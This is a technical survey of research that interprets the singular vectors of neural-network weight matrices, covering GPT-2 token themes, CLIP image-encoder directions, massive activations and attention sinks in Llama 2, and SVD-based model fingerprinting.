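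The MLP matrices covered more varied subjects, from politics to online business, and their vectors stayed readable further down the spectrum. By about the hundredth vector, most had no theme that Millidge and Black could recognise. Overall, they judged 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks to be highly interpretable. (A block is one attention layer plus its MLP.) They also listed tokens for individual MLP neurons and found that most neurons mixed unrelated subjects.

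The vector with the largest gain was usually an exception. The tokens at its two ends were almost always the most and least frequent ones, so the direction a head amplifies most tended to be the least informative about the head's subject. The lengths of the token vectors may be part of the reason. *Traveling Words* measured these lengths in the smallest GPT-2 and found that rare tokens such as "SPONSORED" had the longest vectors, while "for", "in" and "at" had the shortest. Each token's score is a dot product, so a token with a long vector tends to land near the top or bottom of the list for any direction.

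As a control, Millidge and Black ran the same procedure on matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes, so the unembedding matrix doesn't make just any direction look meaningful. The control doesn't show that singular vectors are more meaningful than other directions a trained head can write to. If a head's 64 write directions all concern places, a random mixture of them would probably also give a list of places. A stricter control would compare the singular vectors with random directions in the same 64-dimensional subspace.

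### Counting the readable directions

To quantify their impression, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 read directions of all 24 MLP input matrices by hand, 960 in total. This took about six hours, or 22 seconds per direction. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected any that clearly mixed several themes. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. Most directions in the early blocks failed, and many that passed concerned grammar or word fragments, such as adverbs ending in "-ly".

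Labelling the attention heads by hand would have taken another hundred hours, so the researchers tried using GPT-3 instead. One prompt asked what most of the words in a list had in common, and a second asked GPT-3 to check the answer. A direction counted only if it passed both. Among the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, the share that counted rose with depth again, often from 40–50% to 80–90%.

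The two methods gave different results across ranks. When people labelled the directions by hand, the first was usually uninterpretable, the middle ones were interpretable most often, and the share fell again towards the fortieth. GPT-3 labelled about 70–80% as interpretable at every rank up to 30. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency and did not resolve it. Their prompt may partly explain it. One of its worked examples was a list of very common tokens, including "the", "and" and "of", with the model answer that most of them were prepositions. The first singular vector tends to produce lists like this, so GPT-3 had an example of accepting the kind of list that the human labellers rejected.

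GPT-3's labels also changed with the number and choice of worked examples. If one example was about fire, GPT-3 might label unrelated lists as fire too, and with too many positive examples it gave themes to lists that had none. The checking prompt caught only some of these errors. There was no set of correct labels to compare against, and Millidge and Black sometimes preferred GPT-3's label to their own. Both methods show the rise with depth, so that finding is safer than the exact percentages, which depend heavily on how strict the labeller is.

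### Deleting a direction

A list of tokens is only a description. To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, Millidge and Black removed it from the weights:

W′ = W − σuvᵀ

Deleting a singular vector removes one term of the decomposition and leaves the others unchanged. In one experiment, GPT-2 was given a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", and singular vectors of layer 22, head 3 were deleted one at a time. Deleting the vector associated with fire reduced the log-probability of "fire" substantially more than deleting the others. Deleting a vector associated with ice increased it, so that term must have been lowering the probability of "fire".

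In both cases the token list correctly predicted which word would be affected, and in which direction. But the model's overall behaviour rarely changed. Millidge and Black thought this was because many layers do similar work, so when a direction is removed from one head, others can still supply the same word. When a reader asked about deleting every interpretable direction, or every uninterpretable one, they said they had not tried it and suspected it would damage the network too much. Another reader proposed finding all the write directions for "fire" throughout the model, removing only their direct contribution to the output, and measuring accuracy on sentences where "fire" comes next. This would show how much of the model's ability the readable directions account for. Millidge and Black agreed it was a good experiment.

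### Ties and word counts

Readers also pointed out that nearly all the singular values in the original plot of a head's spectrum seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. Such near-ties would make the individual vectors arbitrary. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because the drop to zero after the 64th value had squashed the earlier values together. In a new plot, the values decayed roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none were extremely close to their neighbours.

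This answers the objection better for the largest singular values than for the smallest. Suppose the values fall from 10 to 0.6 over 64 directions, each about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between neighbours is then 0.44 at the top but only 0.03 at the bottom. Adding 0.01 to the two off-diagonal entries that link a pair of neighbours would rotate the top pair by about 1 degree and the bottom pair by about 18. Themes at the lower end could therefore be blurred even if the model represents them cleanly.

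Another objection was that readable singular vectors might reflect only which words tend to occur together. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, counts how often each word occurs in each document, gives frequent words less weight, and takes the SVD of the resulting table. Its dimensions are often readable too, even though it uses no neural network, and the reader who raised the objection recalled that the two ends of a dimension could form a pair of opposites.

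Saxe and colleagues' linear network shows how this could happen, since its singular vectors were those of the table it learned from. The themes can still be real, but the objection means that a list of words about fire is weak evidence for any particular computation involving fire. The same reader suggested that the loose word associations in early layers might match those found by latent semantic analysis, while later layers might hold relationships that word counts miss. Comparing the network's singular vectors with those from latent semantic analysis would test this.

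Others pointed out that an SVD can return only a limited number of directions. Millidge and Black conceded a related limitation, which is that the directions GPT-2 actually uses might combine several singular vectors, and their method could not rule this out.

### A patchy replication

*Traveling Words* repeated the analysis in 2023 on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. It covered the first, middle and last layers, and listed tokens for both the read and the write direction of each pair. No head in the first layer had an interpretable pattern. One head in the middle layer did, with terms from politics and chemistry, and so did 9 of the 12 heads in the last layer.

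In one head of the last layer, most of the pairs concerned jobs and industries. "Dairy" on the read side went with "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) on the write side, "engine" with "drivers", and "trading" with "Sales". These pairs look more like a mapping from one word to a related one than just a shared topic, a distinction that a single list can't show. Other heads specialised in gendered words, place names, personal names, or letters and numbers, and two dealt mainly with punctuation and formatting.

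The study also passed 100 common nouns through each head's whole output-value matrix, and the results in the last layer were consistent with the themes of the singular vectors. However, the heads with the largest outputs promoted "the", "and" and commas. This fits Millidge and Black's finding that the top singular vector mostly tracks token frequency.

The pattern across layers may be due to the method as much as to the model. The unembedding matrix is designed for the final residual stream, so a meaningful direction in layer 0 could still give a meaningless list of tokens. Early heads also handle spelling and position, which word lists describe badly.

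The same explanation may apply to query-key matrices, where Millidge and Black had no success. They suggested that attention often depends on the order of tokens rather than their meaning. For example, a head that looks for whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token works the same way for any token. *Traveling Words* was slightly more successful. In the last layer, the singular vectors on the side of the token doing the attending had themes like those of the output-value matrices, but the vectors on the side of the attended token had none.

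### From image filters to CLIP

Image networks have no vocabulary, so researchers had to interpret their singular vectors in other ways. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They flattened each filter into a row of a matrix and took the SVD of that matrix, so each read direction was a pattern over a small patch of the layer's input. They recorded which directions responded strongly to at least 75% of the images in a class, and generated images to activate those directions. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, this showed which directions several digits shared and which belonged to only one.

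In March 2026 Gentile and colleagues described the singular vectors of CLIP's image encoder in words. They could do this because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, where a picture of a dog lies near the phrase "a dog". They concentrated on the last four layers of a 24-layer version, which have 16 heads each and 64 directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. They carried each write direction into the shared space by applying CLIP's final normalisation and projection. Images and texts form separate clusters there, so the researchers also subtracted the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each candidate phrase. The phrases came from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries. The decomposition needs no data, and Gentile and colleagues call the whole method data-free, but they computed the average image vector from a large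 image dataset.

Listing the nearest phrases, as Millidge and Black did with tokens, can miss part of a vector's meaning. If a vector represents a red apple and no phrase in the database does, the list may contain only apples or only red things. Gentile and colleagues therefore approximated each vector by a weighted sum of a few phrases, with no negative weights. Their algorithm, COMP, begins with the phrase most similar to the vector and subtracts its contribution. It then picks each further phrase γ by the highest value of

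⟨r, γ⟩ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the phrases already chosen)

where r is the part of the vector still unexplained. After each choice it refits all the weights. With λ = 0 the algorithm cares only about accuracy and may collect unrelated phrases. Suppose one candidate matches r with a similarity of 0.30 but has an average similarity of only 0.1 to the earlier phrases, while another scores 0.25 and 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the value used for most descriptions, their totals are 0.33 and 0.43, so COMP chooses the second even though it matches r less well.

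The results were often specific. The top write direction of one head in the last layer was described by "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar phrases, and the head's other leading directions also represented colours. Another head represented materials, and a third represented letters, apparently because CLIP reads the watermarks on photographs. One direction in an earlier layer combined "two girls", "doublepack" and "two credit cards", which suggests the number two. Gentile and colleagues found heads with similar specialities in three other versions of CLIP.

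### Testing the descriptions

COMP's descriptions are coherent partly because the algorithm rewards coherence, so Gentile and colleagues measured coherence and accuracy separately. GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of each set of phrases from 1 to 5, and accuracy was the cosine similarity between the vector and its reconstruction from the phrases. Listing the nearest phrases gave coherent but inaccurate descriptions, and adding more phrases barely improved accuracy. Choosing phrases for accuracy alone gave accurate but incoherent descriptions. COMP fell between the two. None of the methods reproduced every vector exactly, even with 50 phrases, and accuracy was lower in earlier layers and for read directions.

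They also replaced the last layer's write directions with their reconstructions, and the model's accuracy at classifying images hardly changed on four datasets. This is better evidence than a coherence score because it shows that the model can classify those images about as well without whatever the phrases left out.

In another test, they searched a collection of 12 million images for those whose vectors at the same layer were most similar to each singular vector. A model that can read images rated how well these images fitted the phrases, and the ratings were high, especially in the last layer. The test confirms that the phrases describe the direction, but not that the head put the content there, because the image vector at that point also contains everything earlier layers have added.

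### Raising and lowering the gains

Gentile and colleagues then edited the singular values themselves. The clearest success was on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats. A model that relies on the background gets these wrong. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to rate how closely each of the 4,096 directions related to backgrounds or locations, based on the direction's phrases. They then set the singular value to zero for every direction rated 3 or more out of 5.

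| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions deleted | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads deleted, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions deleted | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the gain came from choosing the right directions. The phrases had correctly identified parts of the network that carried background information. However, deleting whole heads, which the earlier method chose from their activations on images, already achieved most of the improvement. Working with individual SVD directions added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group.

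A second edit was meant to make CLIP ignore violent, sexual and other unsafe content. The researchers set the gain of strongly related directions to zero and the gain of moderately related ones to −1, so that the head would write the opposite. Because the −1 replaces the original gain, a direction that started at 0.1 would be reversed and become ten times as strong. They then tested whether unsafe queries returned the matching safe item among the first ten results. The success rate went from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, though it did worse than the edited model on safe queries.

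Edits based on the same kind of description worked well for backgrounds but barely worked for unsafe content. The edits changed only attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder, so the unsafe content could still come from CLIP's text encoder, its MLPs or its earlier layers. Redundancy had weakened the GPT-2 edits in much the same way.

In the third experiment, the researchers scaled all the gains up or down according to how relevant the phrases were to a classification task, never reducing a gain by more than 20%. Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets, from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random scaling slightly lowered accuracy on all three.

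### What a coherent word list proves

A coherent list shows that training has aligned a direction in the weights with a group of related words, and the Gaussian control makes chance an unlikely explanation. But most of the direction may do something the list leaves out. When Millidge and Black turned the top tokens of a GPT-2 singular vector back into a vector, its cosine similarity to the original was only about 0.5, which corresponds to a quarter of the original's squared length.

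In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether the theme of a head's word lists predicts when the head matters. They used Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and gave it prompts that stated something false and then asked for the fact. One prompt claimed that Australia's official language is Indonesian, then continued with "The official language of Australia is". They measured how far each head favoured the true answer over the false one, split the results by the type of answer, and then listed the tokens for each head's singular vectors.

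| Head | Answers it affected | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 18 | locations and languages | locations and languages |
| Layer 19, head 31 | locations and languages | some US geography; "aluminum", "algae", "almond" |
| Layer 24, head 5 | locations and languages, in opposite ways | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| Layer 21, head 7 | organisations | food, clothing and hobbies |
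| Layer 16, head 17 | organisations | hard to interpret, with no geography |

The lists fit the first head well and the two organisation heads badly. It is easy to read the wrong theme into a short list. Campregher and colleagues describe "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as materials, but all three begin with "al", so the vector may track spelling.

A word list also doesn't show whether a head will raise or lower the listed words on a given input, because that depends on the sign of vᵀx, which comes from the activation. Layer 24, head 5, for example, has clear lists and does affect geographical answers, but it favours the false answer when the question is about a location and the true one when it is about a language.

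Even when the list gets the topic right, it may not show what the head does with it. The head in layer 20 is one of several that seem to discourage Pythia from repeating what it has just read, whether or not it is true. These heads help the model give the true answer after a false statement, so the layer 20 head can look like a store of geographical facts. But when Campregher and colleagues made the opening statement true and multiplied these heads' attention to the stated answer by ten, the model gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time. Listing both directions of each pair might have shown this, because a head that suppresses copying should read a word along v and lower the score of the same word along u.

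## Llama 2: the direction behind its largest activations

In Llama 2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the first token's residual stream looks normal until layer 2 makes it hundreds of times longer. The next 28 layers leave it almost unchanged, and layer 31 of 32 brings its length back down. The stream grows along a direction very close to layer 2's top write direction. This means the SVD's prediction can be checked by measuring the angle between the two directions, rather than by judging whether a list of words has a theme.

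### One direction for every spike

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few numbers in a model's stream can be 100,000 times as large as the others. In Llama 2 7B, they appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only for the first token and the first full stop or newline. Their values hardly changed between texts, so the paper likened them to biases, the constants a network adds regardless of its input.

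Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, looked at the whole vector instead of single coordinates. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 rows of text from Wikipedia and collected every stream vector with a norm above 500. The average angle between any two was 3.1 degrees, regardless of the text, the token or the layer. They used the mean of these vectors as the observed direction to predict. Because the stream has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would almost always be more than 87 degrees away from that mean.

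### Turning a layer into a matrix

SVD applies to matrices, so a transformer layer must first be approximated by one. Wang and colleagues began with attention and assumed that the input is a single token. That token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so the query and key matrices have no effect. Attention then reduces to Ax, where A is the product of the normalisation weights, the value matrices and the output matrices. This is accurate for the first token of a text, because each token in Llama attends only to itself and to earlier ones, but it is a drastic simplification for most tokens.

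Llama's MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, applies SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) to one result, multiplies the two results together number by number, and applies an output matrix. No single matrix can reproduce the middle steps exactly, so the researchers approximated them with a method they had developed for a vision model and described in *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024). They drew 100,000 random inputs, computed the outputs of the nonlinear part, and found the matrix F₁ that predicts those outputs from the inputs with the smallest total squared error. The product F = F₂F₁F₀ then approximates the whole MLP, where F₀ contains the normalisation weights and F₂ is the output matrix.

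Attention and the MLP each add their output to the stream, so the layer as a whole is

L = (I + F)(I + A) = I + A + F + FA = I + R

The identity I carries the stream through unchanged, and R is what the layer adds. The approximation leaves out one part of normalisation, the division by the vector's size, which matters at layer 31.

At layer 2, the top write direction of L was 6.05 degrees from the observed direction, so about 99% of the observed direction's squared length lies along the predicted one. At layer 31, the angle was only 2.93 degrees. The angles were large in the layers between, as expected, since those layers barely change the spike. The prediction required the weights and some random vectors, but no text.

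### The trigger

The jump happens in the MLP of layer 2, where the average length of the first token's vector grows from 3.49 to 932.25. To find what causes this, Wang and colleagues took the SVD of F alone and fed each of its read directions, at unit length, into the real MLP. Only the top one produced a huge output. This is a stronger test than the angles because the approximation only supplied the directions, and the real MLP produced the outputs.

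When a real token comes first in a text, its vector has a component of about 1.5 along the top read direction at the MLP's input. A vector of length 3.49 pointing in a random direction would have a component of about 0.05. The same token in second place has a much smaller component, unless it is one of the few tokens, such as the full stop, that can also spike in later positions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain why position matters so much in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map pushes it towards the trigger. They found that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary spike when they come first. The full stop and newline don't need this push. When Wang and colleagues removed all attention from the model and fed it one token at a time, the vectors for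 both were still among the five longest after layer 2, along with the vector for the Chinese full stop, which nobody had reported before.

Finally, they removed the component along the trigger just before layer 2's MLP. The huge vectors disappeared, and the model started to produce random text. Deleting a single direction from GPT-2 had rarely changed its general behaviour, so this direction is unusually important to Llama 2.

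A language model can work without such a spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, with a largest activation of 3,818. A different arrangement of normalisation reached a perplexity of 10.0, with a largest activation of 92. Llama 2's later layers probably learned to rely on the spike because it was present during training, for instance by using it to make the first token an attention sink, which draws attention that other tokens don't need.

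### A square, not a straight line

The linear approximation finds the right direction but gives the wrong picture of how the output grows along it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues noticed that for spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU returns nearly the same numbers it receives. The MLP is then multiplying one linear function of its input by another. If h is the normalised input, each output coordinate k is

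yₖ ≈ hᵀSₖh

for a symmetric matrix Sₖ that depends only on the weights. In the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue λₖ of Sₖ is far larger than the rest, and its eigenvector s is nearly the same for all of them. So

yₖ ≈ λₖ(sᵀh)²

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim that one direction triggers the whole spike. But doubling the component along s quadruples the output, whereas a linear map would double it.

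A linear fit can detect a squared response if the response is zero for negative inputs. Suppose an MLP had one input x and returned x² when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is roughly what happens if both matrices respond to the same direction and SiLU blocks negative values. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.8, so the fit detects the dependence on x. But it badly underestimates large outputs. At x = 10, a line through the origin with that slope predicts 8, while the true output is 100. If the MLP returned x² for negative inputs too, the best-fitting line would be flat and the fit would miss the direction. A linear approximation of another kind of MLP could therefore miss the direction the MLP amplifies most.

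Mao, Chen and colleagues revised the account again in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026). SiLU left its input roughly unchanged in only one of their six models, Llama 2 7B, but a single coordinate of the MLP's normalised input controlled the jump in all six. In Llama 2 7B, it is coordinate 310. As its value x grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector, which can be computed from the weights. The jump occurs for only one sign of x, positive in Llama 2 and negative in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

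Their test used the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, where the controlling coordinate is 894. They generated random inputs and swapped the largest number in each into a chosen coordinate. This produced a spike when the coordinate was 894, but not when it was either of two others. Almost all of the effect came from one of the MLP's 8,192 neurons, whereas two neurons dominate in Llama 2 7B.

If both accounts describe the same mechanism, the top read direction that Wang and colleagues found should lie close to coordinate 310. The stream's coordinates need not be special, but training would then have aligned this direction with one of them. Since one or two neurons dominate, someone looking at individual neurons might have found this amplifier without an SVD.

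### Other models

Wang and colleagues found that huge vectors within a model pointed in nearly the same direction across eight language models, with the average angle between them ranging from 1.0 degree in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 8.0 degrees in Pythia-160M. In the other models whose layers they decomposed, the angle between the predicted and observed directions was again small at layers where the spike appeared or vanished. Some models, such as Phi-3 Medium, have several layers where the spike appears and several where it vanishes.

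Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that the spike appears abruptly at one layer across model families. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation weights and the MLP both contribute to the spike. The normalisation weights enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors before the MLP receives it. An SVD of the raw MLP weights would miss this contribution, which is a practical reason to multiply the normalisation weights into the MLP weights first.

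Wang and colleagues found no huge vectors in BERT and similar models, where tokens attend in both directions. They also reported that Mistral lacked them among its first tokens, and suggested that its altered attention mechanism was responsible. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B does produce them, but at the first full stop or at the special token that marks the beginning of a text, if there is one.

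### Ignored or erased

Layer 31 also has a top write direction close to the observed one. The layer removes the spike, though the usual reading predicts amplification. Singular values are never negative, so they measure how much a layer writes but not whether the write adds to what is already in the stream or cancels it.

For a matrix on its own, a gain of zero means that the input is lost. In a residual network the input survives, because the layer only adds to it. If Rx = 0, the layer ignores x and passes it on intact. To erase x, the layer has to write its opposite:

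x + Rx ≈ 0, so Rx ≈ −x

This makes x approximately an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue −1. Suppose R is the diagonal matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1, and the stream is (5, 5, 5). The layer adds (−5, 0, 5), which gives (0, 5, 10).

| Coordinate | Gain in R | Eigenvalue of R | Gain in I + R | Before → after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 → 0 | erased |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 → 5 | ignored |
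| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 → 10 | doubled |

R has the same gain for the coordinate that disappears as for the one that doubles. Comparing each write direction with its read direction would normally distinguish them, since the two directions are opposite when the layer erases something. This can fail here because the gains are equal, so the software may return directions that mix the two coordinates, such as (1, 0, 1)/√2 for reading and (−1, 0, 1)/√2 for writing. These are at right angles, so comparing them doesn't show which coordinate is erased. The eigenvalues do, because they are −1 for the coordinate that disappears and 1 for the one that doubles.

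Wang and colleagues therefore computed the eigenvectors of R. At layer 31, one eigenvector was close to the observed direction and had a relatively large negative eigenvalue. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed the cancellation from real activations when they found that the same MLP produced outputs about as large as the spike and opposite in sign.

In the example, the erased direction has a gain of zero in I + R, yet at layer 31 the spike's direction is the top write direction of I + R. Normalisation, which the approximation leaves out, can explain this difference. It shrinks the incoming vector to a length of about 64 (the square root of 4,096). If the spike still has a length of about 932, the layer has to write about −932 along it to erase it, which is about −15 times the normalised input. A matrix R that captured this exactly would have an eigenvalue of about −15, and I + R would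 have a gain of about 14. The approximation therefore makes the layer appear to flip the spike's sign and amplify it strongly, when the real layer reduces it to near zero.

The division also makes the layer write the same amount regardless of the spike's length. If the spike were twice its usual length, the layer would cancel only half of it. The cancellation works because the spike's length hardly varies.

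### Gradual growth in DINOv2

The idea came from work on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta in which some image patches have abnormally long vectors. In 500 photographs, *SINDER* measured an average length of 434.0 for these patches in the last layer, compared with 57.6 for normal patches. Their average direction differed by only 5.5 degrees from one image to another.

In DINOv2 the vectors grow gradually over many layers, so the researchers multiplied the approximate matrices of successive layers together. Repeatedly multiplying by matrices that amplify the same direction most turns almost any vector towards it. The product's top write direction was very close to the direction observed after layer 20. For Llama 2, Wang and colleagues warned that such a product could attribute a spike to the middle layers when they only pass it on, so they decomposed each layer separately.

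They also repaired DINOv2 by adjusting the singular values of its weight matrices while keeping the singular vectors fixed. Training on 30,000 images pushed each abnormal patch towards its neighbours. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.4% in one test of dividing images into regions without labels. Changing the singular values is therefore enough to reduce the problem, but the training adjusted many of them, so it does not isolate the effect of the largest. The long vectors reappeared in the 7-billion-parameter *DINOv3* (2025), whose developers removed them by training the model with four extra tokens.

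### The direction as a fingerprint

The spike's direction settles during training and barely changes during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues proposed using it to test whether one model derives from another. They compare the top write directions of two models layer by layer and take the smallest angle as the distance between the models. Llama 2 7B was close to its chat and coding versions, while its directions at layers 2 and 31 were nearly 90 degrees from those of Llama 3 8B. The method also correctly traced Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 and not to earlier versions of Vicuna.

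Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this by reordering the coordinates of the stream and all the weights that use them. In *SELF* (2025), such a reordering changed the output scores by only 0.00008 but substantially altered the query and key weights. Reordering would move Llama 2's spike out of coordinates 1415 and 2533, and the angle between the new direction and the original could approach 90 degrees. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that reordering degraded a fingerprint that compares weights directly, while fingerprints built from quantities that reordering doesn't change stayed stable.

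Singular values are one such quantity. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) take the square root of the sum of squared gains in each layer and compare how it varies with depth in two models. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, this comparison distinguished unrelated models from members of the same series better than earlier methods. However, someone could still disguise a model by moving scale between its value and output matrices.

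## The output matrix: its largest and smallest singular values

A direction with a near-zero gain in the unembedding matrix, which scores every token, has almost no direct effect on what the model predicts. The huge first-token vector in Llama 2 lies almost entirely along such directions, yet removing them early in the model can turn its output into gibberish, because other matrices act on the residual stream before the unembedding does. A large gain can also overstate a direction's effect, since part of it may not change the prediction at all.

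### Token groups at the top

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembedding matrices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Five lines of code compute the SVD and print the tokens with the highest entries in each left singular vector. These vectors have one entry per vocabulary token, so they can be read directly, unlike directions in inner layers. Miyashita listed 20 tokens for each of the top 30 vectors.

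| Model | First gain | Second gain | Ratio | Some of the token groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | punctuation and words like "the"; "VALID", "RESULT"; "Arguments", "Errors" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | English words in old spelling; French adjectives; closing brackets from code; "ironically", "inevitably" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | Korean characters; mixtures of unrelated languages |

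The old spellings in Gemma use the long s, which looks like an f and which printers used before the nineteenth century, as in "myſelf" and "Monſieur". After the first value, Gemma's gains fall in steps, while Qwen's decline slowly from 22.88 to 14.31 over the next 18 places. GPT-OSS's gains decline most gradually overall.

Miyashita also compared the base versions of Gemma and Qwen with their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma's token groups did not change. In Qwen, the token groups for some vectors had contained only brackets and punctuation, but after instruction tuning they contained words in Turkish, Korean and English.

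### From the matrix to the model

These lists show which tokens' scores would rise together if the final stream moved along a given direction. Miyashita also draws conclusions about training data, control and safety, but did not run the models to test them.

One inference is that Gemma must have trained on many old books, but the same pattern could appear if these tokens were rare in the training data. Miyashita notes that tokens missing from the training data can end up with rows that all point the same way. Other leading groups in Gemma contain "GEBURTSDATUM" (German for "date of birth") and "AssemblyCulture", which look more like leftovers from web templates and program code than a major part of any training set. A tight group of tokens therefore doesn't show whether the model saw them often or hardly at all.

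Miyashita also suggests that Gemma's few dominant directions make its output easier to control. The size of the first gain is weak evidence for this, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three tokens have the rows (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, -1). The top read direction is the first coordinate, with a gain of 8.7, and the second coordinate has a gain of 1.4. But moving the stream along the first coordinate changes all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting the average row before taking the SVD removes this component. The five lines of code skip that step, so some of the large first gain in Gemma and Qwen may have no effect on their predictions. The code also leaves out the learned weights of the final normalisation.

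The change in Qwen's token groups is also hard to interpret. The code lists tokens from only one end of each vector, so a flipped sign would replace the whole list. From the second to the twentieth, neighbouring gains differ by only about 2.6% on average, so near-ties could also have mixed or reordered the vectors. Comparing the subspaces of the two versions would show how much instruction training changed them.

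The safety claim concerns several Qwen vectors with words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. They appear in both the base and the instruction-trained version. Miyashita concludes that later training does not remove the problem, and recommends this analysis as a standard check before release. However, every token in the vocabulary has a row in the matrix, whether or not the model ever produces it. Training can make a model avoid a word by changing earlier layers, so that the final stream rarely points towards that word's row. Checking this would require running both versions and counting how often they produce the words.

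Miyashita also used the SVD to look for glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically. The score for token t is

σ₁|u₁(t)| + σ₂|u₂(t)| + …

where u(t) is the token's entry in a left singular vector. Tokens more than two standard deviations below the mean became suspects. In GPT-OSS there were 9,819 of them, including a Chinese token already known to cause trouble. But σu(t) is just the component of the token's row along the matching read direction, so short rows get low scores. Measuring the length of each row would probably give a similar list without an SVD.

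### Removing directions from Llama 2

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the smallest singular values in three sizes of Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the unembedding has one very large singular value, whose direction tracks token frequency. The rest decline slowly until a drop at the end. Cancedda called the 5% of read directions with the smallest gains "dark", by analogy with dark matter, and initially guessed that a model could store information there for later use without disturbing its next prediction.

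To test this, Cancedda sorted the unembedding's read directions by gain and split them into 20 equal bands. The stream of the 13B model has 5,120 dimensions, so each band contains 256 directions. A filter then keeps some of the bands and removes the rest of an activation:

x′ = KKᵀx

where the columns of K are the directions to keep. Cancedda applied such filters either to the output of one MLP or to the whole stream after one layer. The model then processed 405 English prompts, 13,268 tokens in total, and Cancedda measured its loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. If the dark directions held only noise, removing them should hardly have affected the loss.

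The MLPs in layers 0 and 3 (Cancedda counts from 0) mattered far more than the others. When the filter acted on the layer 3 MLP, the loss stayed high until the last 5% of directions were restored. Removing the same number of random directions raised the loss less.

### Attention sinks

The reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. If three tokens have equal scores, each gets a third of the attention, and the head copies a mixture of all three. If the first token's score is higher by 5, it gets about 99%, and the head copies almost nothing from the other two. A token that absorbs spare attention is called an attention sink, and in many language models it is the first token.

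For this to work, the head must also copy little from the sink itself. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) gives the example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head's value vector, which holds what it would copy, is smallest for the first token and largest for an apostrophe, so attending to the first token lets the head do almost nothing.

In Llama 2 13B, the layer 3 MLP gives the first token a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark band. The vector remains until the last few layers replace it with the model's prediction. In the 7B model, the MLP that does this is in the second layer, where Wang and colleagues found the jump in the length of the first token's vector.

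A direction that one matrix suppresses can still affect the model through another. For example, a direction can have a gain of 0.001 in the unembedding and a gain of 1 in a head's key matrix, which helps determine where the head attends. A component of 100 along that direction would change any token's score by at most 0.1 but would contribute a vector of length 100 to the key.

Cancedda confirmed the role of the first token by swapping the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. Each token received the component from the same position in another text. The first token was the same in every text and could attend only to itself, so the swap changed all the tokens except the first.

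Leaving the dark band out of the swap should have lowered the loss sharply if the band carried important information about each text, but it did not. The swap replaced real values with other real values, so it could have missed a role that is the same in every text. When Cancedda instead deleted components from the first token alone, restoring the last band did lower the loss sharply. Together, the two tests make a good case that most of the damage came from breaking the attention sink.

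Wang and colleagues found that a model's huge vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so one direction may account for much of the damage, and the results don't show that all 256 are needed. Removing random directions does less damage partly because a random 5% of directions would usually contain only about 5% of the vector's squared length.

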